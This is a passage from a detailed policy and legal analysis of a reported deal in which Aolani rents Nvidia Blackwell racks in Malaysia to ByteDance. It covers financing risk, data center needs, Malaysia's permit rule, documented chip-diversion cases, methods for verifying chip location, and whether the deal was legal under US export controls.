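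Nscale warns in its main prospectus that a few customers provide much of its revenue, but does not name ByteDance. The supporting documents include a $105 million loan agreement, with the Australian bank Macquarie acting as agent for the lenders. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes how this agreement names a contract between Nscale and Spring, which the Financial Times then linked to ByteDance.

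So a search of the filings for "ByteDance" would have found nothing. A search for Aolani's customers should likewise include ByteDance's subsidiaries, and loan documents may reveal more than a company's description of its own business.

Macquarie's group lent about $45,600 per chip, slightly more than Indosat paid per chip for complete racks, so the loan may also have covered networking and other equipment. Nscale's revenue in 2025 was $33 million, of which 73% came from Spring and about $9 million from other customers. Repaying the loan over five years at 8% interest would cost about $26 million a year. Without Spring, Nscale would have needed money from its shareholders to keep up the payments.

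Nscale had hoped to do much more business with ByteDance. In April 2025 it was seeking $1.8 billion in private loans based on a possible $2 billion ByteDance contract for 27,000 GB200 chips, according to an offering document cited in *AI startup Nscale chases ByteDance deal and US$1.8 billion in debt* (Arroyo and Ford). The chips, data center leases and customer contracts would serve as collateral. ByteDance said the $2 billion figure "significantly overstates the scale of any possible cooperation".

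Nscale was only 11 months old and had reason to present the contract as nearly final, because lenders would not have offered so much without the contract. The Journal's figure of 36,000 chips for the Malaysian cluster could be too high for the same reason if it came from people raising money for Aolani.

The Financial Times reported that Nscale's leases to Chinese companies were worth about $3 billion in total by late 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) rates the report as a rumor because its sources are unnamed. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) adds that the deals are at different stages. The $3 billion is therefore the value of multi-year agreements, not money Nscale has received. ByteDance's leases are in Norway and Iceland, while Tencent plans to use about 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia.

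Nscale has also become less dependent on a single customer. Its largest, which the prospectus again does not name, provided 52% of revenue in the first half of 2026. The company expects that share to fall below 20% this year as contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic grow.

### What dependence on one customer means

Many neoclouds depend on one customer, and this does not always worry lenders. According to *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO* (Garfinkle, 2025), CoreWeave earned more than half of its $1.9 billion revenue from a single customer when it was preparing to sell shares. Lambda's loan received an investment-grade rating even though its chips serve only one company, because that company is likely to pay.

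ByteDance is probably a good credit risk too, which matters because a lender to Aolani would be relying mainly on ByteDance's ability to pay. In September 2026 ByteDance borrowed $29.6 billion after banks had offered more than $30 billion (Dina, 2026, *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia's second-biggest loan this year*). It could have bought the entire Malaysian cluster with less than a tenth of that if the export rules had allowed it.

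That protection could be weaker if ByteDance signs through a subsidiary, as it did with Nscale, because a subsidiary's promise is worth little unless the parent guarantees it. It could also weaken if ByteDance is willing to pay but no longer allowed to use the chips, a risk that the November 2026 licensing rule has made much more concrete. The contract would have to specify whether ByteDance still owes rent in that case.

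The chips would not fully protect the lenders as collateral. Under the assumptions above, Aolani would still owe about $1.6 billion after two years, or roughly $45,000 per chip, which is more than Indosat paid per chip for new racks. To recover the debt from the chips, the lenders would have to sell or rent out 36,000 used GPUs at once, possibly after new rules had driven other Chinese customers out of the region. A $1 billion prepayment would reduce the debt to around $26,000 per chip, so lenders would have good reason to insist on one.

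Dependence on ByteDance also weakens Aolani's claim to be an independent cloud company. Aolani may well own the racks and control who can log in. But if it discovered that ByteDance was breaking the terms of use, it could hardly afford to use its legal power to cut off service, because it would lose the money for loan payments of more than $600 million a year.

Lenders can provide some outside oversight. Faisal reports that the Macquarie loan required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and to report suspicious configurations. The condition is valuable because Nscale could lose its financing by ignoring it, although the lenders would also lose money if the customer had to leave. A reviewer should ask whether Aolani's lenders have imposed anything similar.

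How much Aolani relies on ByteDance now depends on who rents its newer machines. In March, the planned cluster would have made up about 96% of Aolani's hardware by value, and ByteDance was already renting some of the rest. If ByteDance rented all of the roughly 26,000 GPUs outside the Nvidia agreement and other customers rented the 22,000 covered by it, ByteDance would have about 54% of the chips. That is close to the share of Nscale's revenue that came from its largest customer in early 2026, but Aolani would first have to find customers for all 22,000.

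## Housing the racks in Malaysia and checking that they stay there

The racks can earn rent only in a building with enough electricity and cooling. The building also matters to anyone assessing the deal, because racks running in a known data center are harder to divert unnoticed than racks in a warehouse.

### What 500 racks need from a building

A GB200 NVL72 rack typically draws 120 to 130 kilowatts (kW) at full load, so 500 of them would need:

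500 × 120 kW = 60 megawatts (MW)

500 × 130 kW = 65 MW

Cooling, storage and network equipment use additional power. At the 2.1 kW per GPU that Aolani's figures imply, the total would be roughly 75 MW. The extra 10 to 15 MW is a realistic allowance for this equipment in a hot climate, so the two estimates support each other.

The building must also supply enough power to each rack. Many older data centers supply 5 to 15 kW per rack and cool the machines with air. A GB200 rack needs about ten times as much power and is cooled by liquid flowing through metal plates on its chips, so the building needs pipes to every rack. It also needs a strong floor. A letter from two US senators, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), quotes Jensen Huang describing a Grace Blackwell system as "nearly two tons". At that weight, 500 racks would weigh almost 1,000 tons. Aolani would need a new hall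 or a thoroughly refitted one, which narrows the list of possible sites.

Malaysia has many data centers under development. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) mentions 117 approved projects. DayOne, a Singapore data center company, already has two large campuses in the country and has signed contracts for more than a gigawatt of renewable energy, according to Asia Bulletin's *DayOne Secures Over 1GW Renewable Energy in Malaysia in Landmark TNB Partnership*. Xinhua's *Malaysian, Singaporean firms explore 1.5 GW power solution for Selangor data center* (2026) reports that DayOne is exploring an on-site power supply of up to 1.5 gigawatts for another development, in Selangor. The full 1.5 gigawatts would be enough for 20 clusters of the reported size. Energy contracts and plans do not mean that the halls are finished, but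 they suggest that a tenant needing 75 megawatts would not stand out.

News coverage so far has not named a site or landlord for the cluster. In September 2026, Aolani mentioned two "AI factories" for its newest GPUs, presumably one in Malaysia and one in the Philippines. Xinhua reports that Aolani's letters of intent for another 500 MW cover several Malaysian sites designed to the Tier III standard, which lets staff service any part of the power or cooling system without shutting down the machines. Neither announcement gives an address. An outsider could check trade records of Aivres's shipments for the delivery address, or look for a Malaysian landlord that has told its shareholders about a new tenant of this size.

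### Malaysia's permit rule

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister at the time, Zafrul Aziz, said that the United States had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received (Fortune, 2025). On 14 July the trade ministry announced that, with immediate effect, anyone exporting high-performance US-origin AI chips or moving them through Malaysia to another country (transhipment and transit) would need a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 (The Star, *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips*, 2025).

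The directive behind the announcement is narrower. The Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim explained in August 2025, in Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), that the duty to notify the authorities applies only to an exporter who knows or has reason to suspect that the chips may serve a "restricted activity". The Act defines this as work on weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealings with people who do such work. The procedure has four steps:

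1. The exporter compares the product with the technical limits in the directive. The main category copies the US definition of advanced chips, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, so it includes Blackwell.
2. If the exporter suspects a restricted activity, it sends an assessment form to the Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the shipment.
3. The secretariat decides whether the shipment may go ahead with a permit.
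4. The exporter applies for the permit and attaches a re-export license from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export classification.

A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to RM20 million, or roughly $5 million, which is about the price of one rack in the reported cluster. An individual faces a fine of up to RM10 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. An unintentional breach carries half these maximums. For a company moving hundreds of racks, the fine would be a minor cost, so the prison term is probably the stronger deterrent.

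An exporter sending racks to a commercial AI company in China could argue that it had no reason to suspect a link to weapons, so it had nothing to declare. Baker McKenzie was unsure how closely the ministry would examine such exports. Rahmat Lim thought the ministry might still demand notice for every shipment, as its public announcement implied. Where the ministry does require a permit, the exporter also has to show a US license under the fourth step, which closes much of the gap.

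The directive covers chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. It does not cover chips that arrive to stay, or who uses them.

| Event | Do the chips leave Malaysia? | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Aivres ships racks to Aolani for use in Malaysia | No | No |
| ByteDance's engineers use the racks from China over a network | No | No |
| Chinese engineers bring data to Malaysia, train a model there and take it home | No | No |
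| Aolani moves racks to another Malaysian building | No | No |
| Someone sends racks to China | Yes | Yes, if the exporter has reason to suspect a restricted activity; in every case, according to the ministry's announcement |

The third row is based on a Wall Street Journal article summarized by Fortune (2025). According to the article, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, used servers with Nvidia chips there to build AI models and planned to take the models back to China. Malaysia's trade ministry said in June that it was looking into the matter, including whether the engineers had broken any domestic law. The engineers did not move any chips, so counting the servers before and after the visit would have found nothing wrong.

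#### Official statements since November 2026

Malaysian ministers have mostly promised to cooperate with the US rule on remote access. Zafrul's successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data center operators should comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The ministry planned to notify all 117 approved projects once Washington formally communicated its requirements. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the ministry also asked how the rule treats data center services for third parties. Aolani needs the same answer, because its business consists of such services. The day after Johari's statement, a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would review chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs (Alhadjri and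 Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

On 1 December, more than a year after the permit rule took effect, Johari told parliament that Malaysia lacked proper records of who buys the chips. He asked the United States for the names of the importers, as The News International reported in *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The government therefore had no reliable list of who owned the racks, although it would have to notice if any went missing.

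According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He said Malaysia would not accept similar conditions for Chinese or other foreign companies. Anwar was talking about investment and chip production, so his remarks do not settle whether Malaysia would help stop ByteDance from renting imported chips.

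### Evidence of diversion in the region

The Super Micro case involves the biggest alleged scheme to reach an American court. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", that ordered servers in its own name. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and sent them to Company-1 through its facilities in Taiwan. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

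Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of them went to China, but they give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth did. So the total that reached China was probably well above $510 million, with an upper limit of about $2.5 billion.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Two of the defendants, a co-founder and a manager in Taiwan, allegedly worked to lift the holds. The manager is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space for its purchases.

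Thousands of non-working replicas allegedly took the place of the missing servers. Some were in a rented warehouse for Super Micro's audit in August 2025. Before a US Commerce Department inspection that December, the third defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers to put on the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the two. One of the three defendants has since pleaded guilty, but most of these details are still allegations. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says the defendants deceived it too.

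C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records for signs of diversion. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. The average was $268,000, a little less than Sharetronic charged for one server. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

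C4ADS's 50 shipments are worth about half a percent of Company-1's purchases. Much of the difference comes from C4ADS's method, which counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. Smugglers who repack servers in unmarked boxes are unlikely to name the chips on customs forms. The study is good evidence that the route through Malaysia exists but a poor measure of its volume, which C4ADS itself expects to be higher than its count.

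Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two methods. One starts from known allegations and adjusts for false claims and undetected cases, and the other starts from the number of sellers in China and how much each sells. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, which Epoch assumes is between 10% and 80%.

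At Epoch's conversion rate, 36,000 B200s equal about 90,000 H100s. If the whole Malaysian cluster went to China, it would add about a seventh to Epoch's central estimate of everything smuggled up to 2025. Epoch does not count chips that Chinese customers use remotely, so it would not count the cluster as long as it stayed in Malaysia.

Chips installed in a data center can later be moved. According to The Decoder, The Information reported in late 2025 that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek was training models on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips from data centers in Southeast Asia. In a separate case, US prosecutors charged three people over an alleged plan to send chips from a California hardware company to China through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

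#### Whether anyone has accused Aolani

No published report found so far alleges that Aolani diverted chips, but this is only mildly reassuring because no inspector has published a count of its racks.

ByteDance has little reason to move the racks to China while it can use them from there over a network, and Aolani would risk its rental income and its supply from Nvidia by letting them go. But smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch. If ByteDance left and Aolani could not repay its loans, smugglers might make very attractive offers to whoever took over the racks. An inspector should therefore pay particular attention when racks change owners or stand idle.

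### How an inspector could check

An inspector can compare the serial numbers on Aivres's invoices with those in the data hall. Serial number stickers are weak evidence, as the hair dryer in the Super Micro case shows. A better check is to have the operator start the machines and read the numbers electronically from the GPUs, because a non-working replica cannot provide them.

Even an honest count may be hard to interpret. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia counted servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. The other 50,000 or so might be in China, in storage, or at a site Nvidia did not visit. The low end of Epoch's range for the number diverted is zero.

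A site visit can show whether the hall has the power, pipes and floor space for 500 racks. The landlord can also confirm the lease, which would be a useful test of leases like those in the Super Micro case. A visit is much less valuable with advance notice, because the operator has time to borrow machines or stage replicas. Inspectors also see only what is there that day. In one case in Epoch's list of smuggled chips, a $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia.

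Aolani's racks are liquid-cooled and weigh well over a ton, so they would be harder to move quickly than ordinary servers. In May 2025, Huang cited the weight of these systems to argue that diversion was not happening. The argument is weak for a whole industry, because freight companies move heavier things every day. It is somewhat more convincing for a single building, since removing dozens of racks would require trucks and several days of work that staff should notice and cameras should record.

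Electricity use is an easy additional check. If 500 racks are running at full load, the site's meter should show at least 60 MW. A reading of 20 MW would mean that most of the racks are idle, switched off or gone. Replicas would not hide the shortfall, because they use no power. But the method cannot detect small losses. Ten missing racks would lower the reading by about 1.3 MW, which is less than normal changes in workload do, and other machines could make up the difference.

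Measurements for each rack would be much better. According to LiveNews.co.nz, Aolani has agreed to try out Karman's power management system, which takes these measurements in real time. An inspector or lender could then ask for the data.

**Location software.** Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which the company now requires of neoclouds outside the United States, is supposed to verify where GPUs are. An address reported by the operator's own network would be easy to falsify. Researchers therefore favor methods based on the time a signal takes. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay:

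maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip in southern Malaysia responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it can be at most 200 kilometers away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,500 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 25 milliseconds to respond.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes timing a chip's replies to a server as hard to fool, though less precise than GPS. A cheater can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it has two weaknesses. A skilled attacker might extract the chip's secret key and use it in another device near the server, and a chip may stop replying. Silence may mean that the chip is in China, but it may also mean a power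 cut or a closed network.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), rates signal-based checks and physical inspections as the most feasible ways to check where chips are, ahead of video inspections and inventory software. Signal checks become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows, but inspectors still have to follow up the leads. CSET's researchers also warn that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

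CSET recommends that an independent organization certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia makes Fleet Intelligence and earns money from the customers it would be monitoring. The product's results would be more convincing if BIS or an outside auditor could see the raw data. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can show if a shipment is diverted on its way to Malaysia, but probably not if a rack leaves the country a year later.

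All of these checks concern the location and number of the chips. To find out who is using them, an inspector would need Aolani's customer contracts and login records.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the chips.

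The bill leaves the choice of method open. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips. The law would add little if the department accepted company statements alone, since Company-1 allegedly supplied many of them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman is a blogger without legal experience, but the objection is sound, because the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used the time before an announced inspection to prepare.

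The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement the requirements. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement less than three weeks later, which makes Foster's account more believable.

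As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. It is one of three chip security bills that lawmakers are considering adding to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for that bill on 3 December. His support improves the prospects for chip legislation in general, but the report does not mention the Chip Security Act.

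Even if Congress passes the requirement this month, it might not apply until December 2027. It also may not cover racks already in Malaysia unless they change hands, because the committee's wording applies to chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country.

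## Whether the deal was legal under the rules before November 2026

The reported deal was probably legal under the rules that applied in March 2026. BIS was not enforcing any license requirement for sending Blackwell racks to a company like Aolani, as long as Aolani had no Chinese parent and ByteDance received computing power rather than hardware. Some doubt remains because Aolani's shareholders and its contract with ByteDance are not public, and because the written regulations were stricter than the policy BIS followed.

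### The legal test, question by question

An exporter has to work out what it is sending, where, to whom and for what use. The table applies these questions to the deal as the Journal described it.

| Question | Answer for the reported deal |
|---|---|
| What does the exporter send? | Racks of B200 chips, which belong to the most tightly controlled class of AI hardware |
| To which country? | Malaysia, where BIS was enforcing a license requirement only for recipients with Chinese headquarters or parents |
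| Who receives the racks? | Aolani or one of its subsidiaries |
| Who is the recipient's ultimate parent? | Apparently not a Chinese company, but Aolani does not publish its shareholders |
| Is any party on the Entity List? | ByteDance and Aivres were not, and nothing suggests that Aolani was; Inspur Group was, but has no reported role in the sale |
| What is the end use? | Commercial AI research and services, according to the Journal |
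| Does remote access count as an export? | Almost certainly not under the rules of the time |

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), the controls on the most powerful chips also cover the computers that contain them. It therefore makes no difference that Aivres sells finished racks instead of loose chips.

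The Entity List answer would be less simple if the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had not suspended the affiliates rule.

The end use matters even when the hardware stays in Malaysia. In May 2025 BIS published a policy statement on controls that may apply to chips used to train AI models. Foreign companies that train models for Chinese parties may be added to the Entity List if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. This can happen even if no one has violated an export rule. Aolani therefore had a reason to ask what ByteDance was training, although nothing in the reporting on the Malaysian plan suggests a military use.

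A separate control on supercomputers covers only machines in, or on their way to, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, so the size of the cluster in Malaysia was not a legal problem in itself.

### The headquarters rule

The headquarters rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and took effect on 17 November of that year. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any country if they are for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"), such as China.

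BIS said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up cloud or data servers in other countries and training their AI models there. The regulation's example is a cloud provider headquartered in China that operates abroad.

A license application from such a company starts with a presumption of denial. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its review of some exports to China, but this would not have helped ByteDance buy Blackwell racks for Malaysia. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), the relaxed review covers only chips with total processing performance (a measure that combines speed and numerical precision) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but the B200 does not because its bandwidth is about 8,000. BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China,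 according to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026).

### The AI Diffusion Rule and a year of doubt

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to send the most powerful chips to any country, with exceptions for buyers and countries that accepted certain security conditions. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

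BIS also moved the headquarters requirement for these chips into the new worldwide requirement. If every foreign buyer needed a license, there was no reason to mention Chinese-owned buyers separately.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. More than a year later, it had not formally removed the rule. As of 8 June 2026, eCFR's online text of *§ 742.6 Regional stability* still contains the worldwide license requirement, in a paragraph that does not mention headquarters.

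This left exporters unsure whether BIS had also stopped enforcing the headquarters requirement. If it had, a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia could have bought Blackwell racks without a license. BIS is unlikely to have intended this. The requirement for a class of weaker chips had stayed in its original place, so a Chinese subsidiary would have needed a license for the weaker chips but not for the best ones. An exporter who read only the text and the announcement could still have concluded that the racks needed no license.

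#### How many chips went through the gap

Some exporters may have acted on this reading. The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" from an unsigned paper that circulated in Washington in late May 2026. A chip industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had been exported this way. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had very likely bought them in large numbers. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reports similar worries inside the administration.

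The estimate comes from one unnamed person, and Nvidia's account makes it harder to believe. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the company could not have shipped such chips without a license, because the Commerce Department had required one in a letter to Nvidia. That letter would have stopped Nvidia's own shipments, but Aivres would probably have been the exporter in the Malaysian deal, and it is not public whether server makers such as Aivres received similar letters.

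#### The guidance of 31 May 2026

Two days after the date on the unsigned paper, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters requirement had applied all along. The promise not to enforce the worldwide requirement covered only chips that were not for companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies.

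The January 2026 rule supports BIS's account, because BIS would have had little reason to keep a presumption of denial for Chinese companies abroad if it thought they no longer needed licenses. But a company accused over a shipment it made in the year before the guidance could still argue that BIS's announcement had misled it.

The guidance also drew attention to a change that increases exporters' legal risk. The 2023 rule applied when the exporter had "knowledge" that the chips were for a Chinese-owned company. The paragraph that now contains the requirement has no such condition, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. BIS could therefore penalize an exporter that believed a customer's false statements about the customer's ownership.

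The guidance left the non-enforcement policy in place for sales to companies without Chinese parents. However, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded earlier that month that the policy was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

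The two lawyers expected little practical effect, since the office cannot force BIS to enforce anything. But the regulation itself required a license, so a sale to Aolani depended on BIS not enforcing that requirement. A cautious lender would have wanted the contracts to specify who bore the loss if BIS decided to enforce it.

#### The allowance for "bona fide operators"

Chinese subsidiaries may have bought chips during the year when the rules were unclear, and those chips may already have been running in data centers. BIS therefore added that, until further notice, the guidance does not require "bona fide operators" who otherwise follow the export rules to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing chips.

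Without the allowance, such operators could have violated General Prohibition Ten, which forbids companies from using or servicing goods they know were exported illegally. Hogan Lovells and Baker McKenzie interpret the allowance as relief from this prohibition. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS did not define "bona fide operator" and that the term could cover several types of company.

BIS did not include new purchases in its list of activities, and it did not promise to overlook the original exports. Instead, it directed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* interprets this as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

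Aolani would need the allowance only if its own racks had required a license, for example because it had a Chinese parent. In that case BIS might not consider Aolani a bona fide operator, especially if Aolani had concealed the parent.

### Whether renting counts as exporting

When a ByteDance engineer in China logs in to a rack in Malaysia, the rack stays there and Aolani keeps possession of it. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as a "deemed export", even if nothing crosses a border, but the license requirements for advanced chips exclude deemed exports.

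The Bureau of Industry and Security knew in 2023 that Chinese companies could rent computers they were not allowed to buy. In the same document as the headquarters rule, it asked the public what further regulations might be needed for customers who develop large AI models on rented computers, and it asked cloud companies how they would recognize such customers. These questions would make little sense if renting already required a license.

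The later rule on remote access also suggests that the earlier rules did not cover it. BIS called the new rule a "logical extension" of the existing requirement for exports to Chinese companies, according to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026). Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, likewise wanted to bring remote use under export control law.

#### The argument that the racks were "for" ByteDance

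The best argument that the deal was illegal depends on the word "for". The headquarters rule covers chips that are for a Chinese company, and racks exported to Aolani could be for ByteDance in the everyday sense. If the rule does cover them, BIS's promise not to enforce the worldwide license requirement would not apply.

The rule's purpose supports this interpretation. BIS wanted to prevent Chinese companies from training AI models on servers abroad, and ByteDance reportedly planned to use the cluster for AI research and development. Greenberg Traurig also advises exporters to check the headquarters and ultimate parent of the end user, as well as those of the immediate customer.

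The narrower interpretation is more convincing, though. The cloud provider in the regulation's example would receive the hardware, and the Bureau of Industry and Security opens its guidance with exports "to" Chinese-owned companies. US export regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods. ByteDance would use the racks without receiving them. Greenberg Traurig's advice does not mention cloud customers, and its reference to distributors suggests that the firm meant hardware resellers.

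Lawyers had already considered a deal with the same structure, INF Tech's rental of Blackwell racks in Indonesia, to be legal. Their opinion is some evidence that ByteDance's deal was legal too, but no court is known to have ruled on this type of arrangement.

#### Nvidia's "by design" argument

Nvidia's spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the rules allow clouds outside controlled countries "by design". This is accurate about the clouds themselves. BIS wrote the headquarters rule to stop Chinese-owned clouds abroad and left other clouds free to buy chips in countries such as Malaysia.

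Nvidia's account of what BIS intended is less accurate for the clouds' Chinese customers. BIS had identified their access to computing power as a possible security problem and was still asking how to deal with it, which is closer to an unfinished policy than to a decision to let Chinese companies train on Blackwell chips. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) calls the difference between restricting shipments and restricting users a central weakness of the controls. Nvidia can be right about the legality even if it overstates what BIS intended.

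### Three versions of the deal

Public reports describe Aolani as the owner of the machines and ByteDance as a customer, but a similar deal could have a different legal result under another contract.

| Version | Did the exporter need a license in March 2026? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's own subsidiary buys the racks | Yes, according to BIS | Whether the headquarters requirement survived the May 2025 announcement |
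| Aolani buys the racks and rents out computing power | BIS was not enforcing a requirement | Aolani's ultimate parent, and what the exporter knows about the end use |
| Aolani buys the racks, but ByteDance pays in advance and controls them | Possibly | Whether ByteDance's rights amount to receiving the racks |

If ByteDance had bought the cluster through a subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore, the subsidiary would have had the same ultimate parent as the rest of ByteDance, and BIS would almost certainly have refused a license. The doubt about the rule gave ByteDance's lawyers an argument in March 2026, but they lost most of it on 31 May. Even before then, renting from Aolani was much safer than relying on unclear drafting that BIS could clarify at any time.

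**Aolani buys and rents out capacity.** The Journal's sources and Aolani describe the deal this way. The headquarters rule does not apply if Aolani has no Chinese parent, even if ByteDance is its largest customer. It also does not matter whether ByteDance signs through a Singapore subsidiary, because the subsidiary is buying a service. Aolani would still have had to refuse a customer it knew wanted to train models for a prohibited military use.

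**Aolani buys, but ByteDance pays early and has control.** Advance payment alone should not change whether the deal was legal. Tencent paid part of its Oracle lease upfront, and a customer does not receive a cluster just by helping to finance it. But if ByteDance negotiated the purchase with Aivres and paid Aivres directly, BIS could argue that ByteDance was the real buyer and that Aolani was the buyer in name only.

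The legal risk depends on how much control ByteDance has over the racks. Customers who rent whole servers often get extensive administrator rights over the software, and using those rights from China is still remote access. The risk grows if ByteDance's staff can enter the data hall and remove equipment, or if ByteDance can have the racks moved. It grows further if Aolani cannot switch the machines off or give them to another customer. If all of these conditions were met, ByteDance would have nearly all the powers of an owner without holding title, and BIS would have a good case that ByteDance had received the racks.

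Who needed the license would then depend on when ByteDance gained control. If the contract gave ByteDance control of the racks in this sense before they left the United States, the exporter should have applied. If Aolani handed over control later, it would have made an in-country transfer to a Chinese company and should have applied itself. A reviewer therefore needs the original contract and every amendment, with dates.

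#### Aolani's ultimate parent

In every version where Aolani buys the racks, if Aolani had a Chinese parent, Aivres would have needed a license for every Blackwell rack it sent to Aolani, whether or not ByteDance became a customer. An exporter could not use Nvidia's vetting as a defense, because the requirement no longer depends on what the exporter knew.

If one company owns most of Aolani, Aolani's ultimate parent can be found by tracing that company's ownership. But Aolani began with a group of investors, and the 2023 rule sets no minimum shareholding for a parent company. At the time, BIS asked the public how to define companies headquartered in China.

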